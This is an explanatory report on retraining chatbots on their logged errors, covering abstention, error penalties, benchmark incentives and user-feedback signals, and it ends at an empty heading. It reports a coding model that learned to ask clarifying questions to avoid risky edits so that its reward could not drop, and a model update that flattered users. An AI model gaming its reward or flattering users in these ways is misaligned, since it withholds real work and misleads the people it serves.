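# Retraining language models on their deployment errors: abstention and rewards for factual accuracy

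## The feedback loop and the terms it needs

Companies that run chatbots record what people ask and what the system answers, and several, including Meta and OpenAI, have used these records to train later versions. One reason is to reduce errors. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes by predicting one word after another, and its false statements are as fluent as its true ones. Retraining on deployment errors means finding false statements in the records and changing the model so that it makes fewer of them, either by answering correctly or by responding that it does not know.

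In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Suppose a member of the public gets "3 July" from a chatbot and replies that the date is wrong. The chatbot may well apologise and withdraw it. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that this kind of improvement lasts only while the user's remark is in the model's context, so the next person to ask may get "3 July" again. The developer has to decide what the next model should learn from the exchange. Teaching it the right date corrects one answer about one person. Teaching it to say that it does not know could do much more good if the habit carries over to other people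 whose birthdays the model would have to guess, but some harm if it carries over to birthdays the model can already give correctly, such as Napoleon's. The user may also be mistaken, in which case the model should learn nothing.

### One pass around the loop

The work starts from the *deployment log*, the stored record of real users' requests, the model's responses and whatever followed. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* reduces each entry to three items: the request, with any earlier conversation needed to understand it; the response; and the user's next message, which may contain a usable lesson.

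The developer has to find the errors among these entries. The easiest to find have a *flag*, a user's explicit report that a response was factually wrong. Complaints in the user's next message can also point to errors, but errors that nobody noticed produce neither flags nor complaints.

Each suspected error then needs checking, because the person who flagged it may be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company did this for a test set. It collected answers that users had flagged, reviewed them, and compiled the correct facts where it could. Reviewers can't always find the correct fact. For example, a private person's birthday may not appear in any source they can consult.

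To turn a confirmed error into a training example, the developer must pair the prompt with a better response, either the right answer or an admission of ignorance. The developer must also decide what other data to include. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system for improving small models in production. The system combines corrected versions of failed responses with "hard negatives" (inputs on which the current model produces something plausible but wrong) and with older material, replayed to preserve the model's existing abilities. It adjusts the proportions to suit the kind of failure it finds.

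Before promoting a retrained model, the system in *Pioneer Agent* tests it on the problem it was meant to fix and on a regression set, which checks for lost abilities. The log can also supply test questions. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the new model on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and counted how often it made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. The two counts could easily differ for birthdays, since a model that changes its answer from 3 July to 4 July when both are wrong still makes an error but no longer repeats the reported one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone and that error rates on them should be far higher than in ordinary use.

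Developers can release a model in stages. OpenAI described in 2025 how it first gives a promising model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model. The log then records the new model's answers, including new kinds of failure. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, found one such failure by monitoring its Composer model. Composer had learned to defer risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it did not write could not lower its reward. Cursor's engineers changed the reward because the rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply.

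The whole feedback loop can take just one day. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran it daily with a small model and simulated users. The model attempted thirty tasks during the day, a judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and the model trained for at most forty steps at night. In the shopping experiments, the model was usually tested the next morning on a fixed set of tasks it never trained on.

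### How training changes the model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for what comes next. All the training methods below adjust the weights, but they differ in what the developer has to supply.

*Supervised fine-tuning* needs demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and an answer for the model to imitate. Training makes that answer more probable after that prompt, and may do the same for similar answers to similar prompts. For GPT-4, human trainers wrote the demonstrations. In the birthday case, the developer would supply the question with either the right date or a sentence such as "I don't know when he was born". The method is simple, but a demonstration doesn't show which other responses are bad, or how bad they are.

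In *preference training*, the developer supplies two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The developer might mark "I don't know" as better than "3 July" in one pair, and the true date as better than "I don't know" in another. Direct preference optimisation, one common version, trains the model directly on such pairs. Kongsilp used it alongside supervised fine-tuning.

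In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses and some procedure gives each one a numerical score, the reward. Training then makes high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less so. The developer has to score the responses but doesn't have to write ideal ones. Cursor used this approach for Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. One way to reduce bad suggestions is to add a separate filter that blocks any with a low predicted chance of being accepted. Cursor's engineers preferred to train Tab itself to stop producing them, which is similar to training a chatbot to withhold a guess.

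If a question has a known answer, a program can set the reward by comparing the response with that answer. Most conversation has no answer key, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses to predict which one they will prefer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the process. Trainers rank several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, the reward model learns to predict the average trainer's preference, and its prediction serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The preferred response may not be accurate, since a trainer who doesn't know when Kalai was born may well prefer a response that includes a date.

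A reward model is only an approximation, and reinforcement learning is good at finding responses that it overrates. Developers therefore usually add a *KL anchor*, a penalty that grows as the trained model's outputs move away from those of the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that training tries to raise becomes

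R(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where R is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence. Suppose the starting model would have said "I don't know" to the birthday question 5% of the time and training has raised this to 50%. The ratio is ten, its natural logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. The anchor keeps a model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It also makes a wanted change expensive if the starting model hardly ever behaved that way, and a model that almost never admits ignorance is in exactly that position.

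### Right, wrong and withheld answers

A *confident error* is a false statement given as fact, with no sign of doubt. An *abstention* is a response that declines to give a specific answer because the model does not know. Safety refusals, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb, are not abstentions and need different training. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining. The *error rate* in this report is the share of all questions the model answers wrongly, so the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%.

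The table below compares two OpenAI models from 2025 and shows why a single number is not enough. The questions come from SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) first reported the scores, from a run without web access, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) later listed them with the abstentions. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

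| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |

Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the figures are useful as a worked example but are weak evidence about current chatbots. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so over a thousand questions it would give about 20 more right answers, but it would also give about 490 more wrong ones. OpenAI uses these numbers to argue that ranking models by accuracy favors guessing, since a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and admitting ignorance has none.

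The smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is still not a reliable source, since more than half of its answers were wrong (26 of every 48). The table is also not a controlled experiment on abstaining, because the two models differ in much besides their willingness to guess. Knowing more does not by itself lower the error rate, measured as the share of all questions answered wrongly. The full-size gpt-5-thinking knew far more than the mini model but had a higher error rate. In the same system card, it got 55% right and 40% wrong, which leaves 5% for abstentions.

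Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so an error rate means little without the coverage beside it. How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the harm of a wrong answer compared with the benefit of a right one.

These categories do not fully match the terms above. The scoring depends only on whether the model gave a specific answer and whether that answer was right. If the date is incorrect, "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not certain" would count as wrong, although it is not a confident error.

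### Where the practice came from

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk bot that learned from its own conversations, before ChatGPT existed. The bot estimated from each human message whether its partner was satisfied. If so, the message became an example to imitate. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the answer became a second kind of training example. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, the bot could pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each kind from its own conversations raised this to 39.7%. When the bot started with 131,000 examples from conversations between people, the gain was only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

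They also tried training the bot on its own replies, which lowered the score from 44.7% to 39.0%, or to 40.4% when they kept only the replies that seemed to have pleased the partner. The conversation partners were paid workers, though, and a reply can resemble a human's without being true.

Meta took the method to the public in August 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a much larger chatbot that could search the internet. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a thumbs-down button that opened a short menu of reasons. One of the choices was "Nonsensical / Incorrect", so fluent falsehoods and gibberish shared a label. Meta planned to retrain the model in successive large batches rather than update it live.

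*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reported on the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x. Independent raters judged 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for its predecessor. This is a real improvement in conversation, but the raters were judging relevance, sense and manners, not factual accuracy. They also reviewed messages that users had marked as nonsensical and judged 53.2% of them good, so either the users or the raters were wrong about many messages. If the raters were right, training directly on the users' marks would have penalized many decent replies.

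Neither project did much to accommodate abstention. The question "What should I have said instead?" only makes sense if there was something better to say, and BlenderBot 3's menu had no option for answers the bot should have withheld.

To reduce GPT-4's false claims about the world, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and gathered additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The wording leaves unclear whether the flagged answers went into the reward models themselves or only showed OpenAI where comparisons were needed.

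OpenAI used GPT-4, rather than users, to produce training data for a related problem: invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text. GPT-4 wrote a response, listed the hallucinations in it, rewrote the response without them, and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times if any remained. OpenAI then added the original and the hallucination-free rewrite as a pair to the reward model's training data.

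OpenAI credits its measures against hallucination with raising accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. The figure covers all the measures together, so the contribution of user flags is unknown. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4's confidence in a multiple-choice answer generally matched its chance of being right after the initial training on text, but that the match was significantly worse after further training. To decline when it is unsure, a model needs some such indication of how likely it is to be right.

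## When declining is the right answer

Even with an exact estimate of its chance of being right, a model would still need a rule for when to answer. The rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The *error penalty*, λ, measures this difference. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so the average score for answering is

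p − λ(1 − p)

An abstention scores 0, so answering is better when this quantity is positive. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, and so

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The fraction on the right is the *answer threshold*, t*. The table lists t* for several penalties, along with the average score for answering a question the model has an 80% chance of getting right.

| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold t* | Average score for answering at p = 0.8 |
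|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

An abstention can also have a cost or a value of its own. *Learning with Rejection* mentions the cost of additional medical tests, and of a telephone system passing the caller to a person. If an abstention earns r points, answering is better when p − λ(1 − p) > r, which moves the threshold to

(λ + r)/(1 + λ)

With λ at 3, lowering r from 0 to −0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.625. An abstention that directs the user to a reliable source might warrant a positive r, which would raise the threshold.

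C. K. Chow described this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a choice between two labels. If the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct label, the system should give a label only when that label's probability is above 1 − c. With c at 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, the same as for λ = 4. The system's probability estimate only needs to be on the correct side of the threshold, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% when it is really 60% will answer at λ = 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

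### Does grading teach models to guess?

Most tests of language models count only right answers, which amounts to setting λ at 0. The threshold is then 0 too, and any guess with a chance of being right beats an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, use this to explain why confident errors persist. Their argument has four premises:

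1. Models will always meet some questions they cannot answer.
2. The most influential benchmarks give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.
3. Under that kind of grading, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.
4. Developers choose data, methods and models that do well on those benchmarks.

If all four are true, developers are selecting for models that guess.

The case that some questions are unanswerable is partly mathematical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that a model whose probabilities fit its training data will have an error rate on such facts at least roughly equal to the share that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training. Facts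 seen once are a guide to how many were never seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. OpenAI also argues that some real-world questions have no findable answer, whatever the model's size or tools, including web search. That seems right, and declining is sometimes the right answer as long as some such questions exist. Better models would still guess less often because they would have fewer gaps in their knowledge.

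Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score a 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair response with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

Anthropic has reported another measure, a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also measures calibration error, which compares models' reported confidence with how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error can't replace an error penalty, because a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score. Their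 survey used leaderboards from June 2025, one of which has since stopped updating, so it is better evidence about the incentives behind 2025's models than about today's.

If a grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is because, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible responses, at least one must have a better than zero chance of being right. The proof assumes that a right answer other than abstaining exists. That assumption fails for questions like those in BBQ, a test of social bias, where the correct choice is often that nobody can tell from the information given. BBQ is part of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, but it wasn't on the HELM leaderboard that Kalai and colleagues examined. The assumption therefore limits the theorem but does little to weaken the argument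 about the main leaderboards.

The premise about developers has the least evidence. In an earlier version of the argument, OpenAI compares two hypothetical models that are alike except that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on most benchmarks. But this shows only which model a developer would choose if benchmark scores were all that mattered. OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of SimpleQA, even though the older o4-mini got more questions right. Developers can evidently accept a lower score to get fewer errors. The weaker claim, that accuracy scores discourage them from making this choice, is much easier to believe.

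### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Their *open rubric* adds the scoring rules to each question so that the model can adjust how readily it guesses. The rules can include a penalty for errors or, equivalently, a reward for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so on either scale the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.75. When errors carry no penalty, the rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess.

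Without a stated scoring rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. When told that errors had no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

GPT-5-mini answered roughly 62 more questions per hundred when told to guess, but got only about six more right. Its *forced answers*, those it gave to questions where it would otherwise have abstained, were therefore right around 9% of the time, so abstaining on those questions as a group was the better choice for any λ above about 0.1. This is an estimate from two separate runs, and answering may still have been the better choice for a few of the questions.

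The main case study ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether each scoring system would encourage a developer to adopt a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the user the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows average scores before and after adding this check.

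| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | λ = 0, rubric stated | λ = 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check appears to hurt every model, even though it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions. When the rubric is stated, the check helps every model at both penalties. At λ = 0, abstaining was pointless, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The small gains in that column therefore come from having a second try.

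Kalai and colleagues report that the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. They still didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

In other experiments, telling models the penalty did little to make them abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told a range of models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the threshold themselves to the confidence the models reported, scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved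 for all ten models at high penalties. All ten still scored below zero, which suggests that the reported confidence was also too high.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the *Nature* paper's wording on twelve versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were reacting to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold. Someone who tested only one threshold could easily mistake this for good judgement.

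Some models do respond in part to a stated penalty or threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more when its confidence was low. But it gave its confidence too little weight relative to the threshold in its instructions. A one-point increase in confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point increase in the threshold. Together, these results support using open rubrics to test whether a model can follow a penalty, but they are poor evidence that stating a penalty will make a model abstain when it should. A developer may have to apply the threshold outside the model or build the penalty into the training reward.

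### Being wrong and being wrong to answer

A reviewer can often tell from a deployment log that a response was wrong. This does not show whether the model should have abstained, which depends on how likely it was to be right before it answered.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, and λ = 3. If it answers them all, its expected score is 900 − 300 = 600 points. Declining them all would score 0, so the model should answer, even though about 100 of its answers would probably be wrong. At λ = 19, the threshold for answering is 0.95, and the expected score for answering them all is 900 − 1,900 = −1,000 points. The model should then decline all 1,000 questions, including the 900 or so it would have got right.

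The flagged part of a log might contain many of those 100 errors and none of the 900 successes. A developer who paired every flagged question with "I don't know" would train the model to decline a kind of question it gets right nine times in ten, even though answering is the better choice at λ = 3. Where the correct answer is available, it makes a better training example than "I don't know".

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own estimate of being right exceeds the threshold. An overconfident model could comply perfectly and still answer many questions it should decline, in which case its estimates need to improve. Another model might have good estimates but fail to act on them. To separate these faults, Moon gave models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The small models' choices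 still barely changed with the threshold, so poor estimates can't have been their only problem.

### Hard cases

The split into right, wrong and abstaining works well for birthdays, but many logged conversations are harder to classify.

A *lucky guess* is the reverse of the 90% case, because the response is correct but the model should have abstained. For example, a model with no idea of someone's birthday might say 3 July and happen to be right. At λ = 1, blind guesses at a birthday lose almost a full point each on average. Users have no reason to flag the correct ones, and if a developer treats those as good examples, the model learns to guess.

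When a question has a *false premise*, the model should correct it. If a user asks what year Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo, the model should say that he lost it. That answer is specific and checkable, and it deserves full credit even though it doesn't give a year. "I don't know" would be an abstention, and a poor one if the model knows how the battle ended. Giving a year for his victory would be a confident error.

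Kalai and colleagues give "What does PGGB stand for?" as an example of an *ambiguous question*. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different expansion, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and all were wrong. Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as a way of abstaining, and a good human assistant would probably make one here. If the model knows two meanings and is unsure only which one the user has in mind, asking is less clearly an abstention, and listing both meanings would be more useful. Clarifying questions should also carry some penalty in the scoring, or a model may use them to avoid risk, as Cursor's Composer did.

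Some answers were true when the model was trained but have since become false. For example, a model asked who runs a company may name last year's chief executive without any sign of doubt. Suppose chief executives leave at random moments, on average once every four years, and the model's information is a year old. The chance that its answer is still correct is about 78%, which is high enough to justify answering at λ = 3 but not at λ = 9. Giving the date of the information would help in both cases. A reviewer must also check the response against the facts on the day the user asked, since they may have changed by the time of the review.

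If the model can search, it has a third option besides answering and abstaining. Say it has a 60% chance of being right from memory and a 95% chance after a search, and that the user's wait takes 0.1 points off the score. At λ = 3, answering from memory scores −0.6 on average, abstaining scores 0 and searching scores 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.7. The model should therefore search, and "I don't know" is the wrong response even though it scores higher than a guess. Abstaining would be right if the model had no search tool, so the log should record which tools it had.

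*Long answers* cause trouble because errors accumulate. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 74%. If one false claim fails the whole biography, the model should decline to write it at λ = 3. Scoring each claim separately is more sensible, because the model then includes the claims above the threshold and leaves out the rest. But this treats all claims as equally important, and a wrong dose in an otherwise accurate paragraph about a medicine could do more harm than the rest of the paragraph does good.

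Finally, *a hedge may contain no information*. "His birthday falls at some point in the year, though sources may differ" is true but useless. It should count as an abstention at best, and a bad one, because the user can't tell that the model doesn't know. "Sometime in autumn" is also vague, but it rules out most of the year, and for Kalai it would be correct. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and don't cover phrases like "I would guess". The method of recognising abstentions can change the results considerably. For one model, Moon compared a score based on each reply's content with one based on whether the first sentence contained an abstaining phrase. The two scores differed by 0.309 points per question, and the method of recognising abstentions accounted for 0.273 of that.

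### Who should set the penalty?

OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking is vague. Any confidence threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with it, so someone still has to choose one.

No single value of λ suits every user. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a wrong birthday, which may do no harm in casual use but could do serious harm in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right, and the appropriate λ is 1 for the casual user and 9 for the hospital. An answer is then worth an average of 0.6 points to the casual user and −1.0 to the hospital. If the developer sets λ at 3 for both, the model answers the hospital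 when it should decline, while setting it at 9 for both denies the casual user a useful answer.

Users know their stakes best, but they rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts. A hospital that runs a chatbot could set a high penalty for errors across the whole service, but the chatbot would then needlessly decline some low-stakes questions, such as when the canteen opens. The model could instead try to infer the stakes from the conversation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests could measure this ability by scoring errors according to their context without stating the penalty, but they add that assessing the different harms is difficult.

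Developers have commercial reasons to keep the threshold low. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but objects that they would make the user experience worse. The formula can account for this, because if abstentions annoy people, r is negative and the threshold falls. But a company loses customers when its chatbot declines too often, while much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on users and on people such as the hospital's patient, who never chose to use the chatbot. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore probably set λ too low. It seems reasonable for developers to set and publish a default, for businesses to raise it where errors are more serious, and for users to have the option of asking for a best guess, which the model clearly labels as one.

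## What users' reactions reveal about errors

Penalizing wrong answers in training requires first establishing which logged answers were wrong. Users' reactions are the easiest evidence to collect because they are already in the deployment log. But most reactions show whether a response pleased or helped someone, and a false answer can please people until they discover the error.

### From flags to silence

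A flag is the reaction most directly about truth, although the user who sends it may be mistaken. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't give a reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the problem could be a false claim, a refusal or an irritating tone. A thumbs-up is even weaker evidence of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a reward based on these ratings. The new model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that the ratings probably made it worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Users in a small trial before the release had liked the model.

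*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta study by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), compared new users' reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot with whether they were still active in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. These are correlations with loyalty, and the comparison did not include accuracy. Hearts are also rare, at about one message in a thousand, and they cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Users would probably also give few hearts to answers that admit not knowing a fact, such as someone's date of birth.

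The user's next message can contain much more information. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chats and trained models on them. They sorted negative feedback into four types, which differ in how much they reveal about truth:

- *A correction* ("No, it's in November") supplies a claim that a reviewer can check.
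- *A complaint without a correction* ("That's wrong") may point to a false statement, but the reviewer has to find it.
- *A request for clarification* ("Are you sure?") expresses doubt or asks for missing detail. People also doubt surprising answers that are true.
- *A rephrased question* usually means that the response missed the point, perhaps because the first question was unclear.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same types to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from the public collections LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were trying out and comparing models, and WildChat, where people were mostly doing everyday tasks. More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, and little of it was positive. Users sometimes praised the model for complying with requests it should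 have refused.

Finding this feedback automatically was difficult. GPT-4o-mini, using a prompt that Liu and colleagues had improved, found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The model is old and small, and a current one would probably do better. Liu and colleagues also checked whether refusals provoked complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. This is mildly encouraging for abstention, but the count covers refusals in general, so it doesn't show how people react to "I don't know".

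Silence is the most common reaction in many logs and the least informative. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, note that users often leave without reacting, or do something as vague as copying the response. UNO, their system for learning from logs, discards every session that has no follow-up. In a made-up example, 1,000 of 10,000 responses are wrong, and users complain about 5% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the right ones. That produces 50 justified complaints and 45 mistaken ones, so a complaint raises the chance that a response is wrong from 10% to 53%, while silence lowers it only to 9.6%. A developer who treated silence as approval would add 950 wrong answers to the training data as good examples.

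Later outcomes can reveal what the user didn't know during the conversation. For example, an airline's chatbot might tell a customer that a ticket is refundable, and the airline might then close the support case as resolved. If the airline refuses the refund a week later, the customer may reopen the case. That is good evidence that an answer which had seemed satisfactory was wrong, as is code that fails when someone runs it. But customers also reopen cases because a payment is late or an employee made a mistake, so a reviewer still has to check whether the chatbot's response caused the problem. Other outcomes are less closely tied to accuracy. Han and colleagues mention a user's return to the chatbot the next day as a possible signal, but a user who believed a false answer might return just as readily.

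### Can a model use a complaint to fix an error?

In 2026 the researchers who had collected the 170,000 pieces of feedback tested how much a complaint helps a model repair a bad response. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, began with 500 difficult prompts, including software problems, mathematics and logic puzzles. They took responses from OpenAI's o3, which they assumed to be correct, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. They repeated this for four kinds of error, making 2,000 cases:

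- *Causality inversion* swaps a cause and its effect. A statement that high inflation led a central bank to raise interest rates becomes a statement that the rate rise led to the inflation.
- *Crucial omission* removes a detail that the answer depends on. A database command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.
- *Entity swap* replaces a name, number or other key item with a related but wrong one, such as one programming library with another.
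- *Logic reversal* flips a condition or comparison, so that an installation goes ahead only if the user is *not* an administrator.

Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user. An "improver" model (either Gemini 3 Flash again or the smaller Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty response twice, once with the complaint and once with only the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the correct fix and judged whether each revision had made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

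| Errors | Improver | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Small (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The figures for the small model on planted errors come from the paper's main text. In the paper's breakdown by type of error, the averages are 49.2% without feedback and 80.8% with it, a slightly smaller gain that leads to the same conclusion.

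The large model found most of the planted errors without help, so a developer could catch many errors by having a strong model reread the log. Feedback still helped with the rest, cutting the large model's failures from 13.7% to 4.4%. More specific complaints helped the small model more. Its repair rate rose from 49.2% to 59.5% when it was told only that the response was wrong, to about 66% when it was told what the problem was, and to 80.8% when it was given the solution.Learning only that the response was wrong, which is close to what a thumbs-down conveys, therefore provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction.

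The model that wrote these complaints had also planted the errors, so it could describe them accurately. The experiment therefore shows the value of accurate feedback, but the BlenderBot project found that real users are often mistaken.

Real complaints can also be too specific to one user to learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but a model that learned from it might give vegan recipes to everyone. They had Gemini 3 Flash pick out the feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. A human reviewer checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

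The results from real conversations are much less certain than those from planted errors. The automatic verdict depended on whether the revision addressed the complaint, but addressing a real complaint may not make the answer right. If a user wrongly insisted that Kalai was born in July, a revision that moved his birthday to July could count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample of verdicts by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. The gains of 19 and 27 percentage points on real complaints are therefore rough estimates.

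### Noisy feedback or biased judges?

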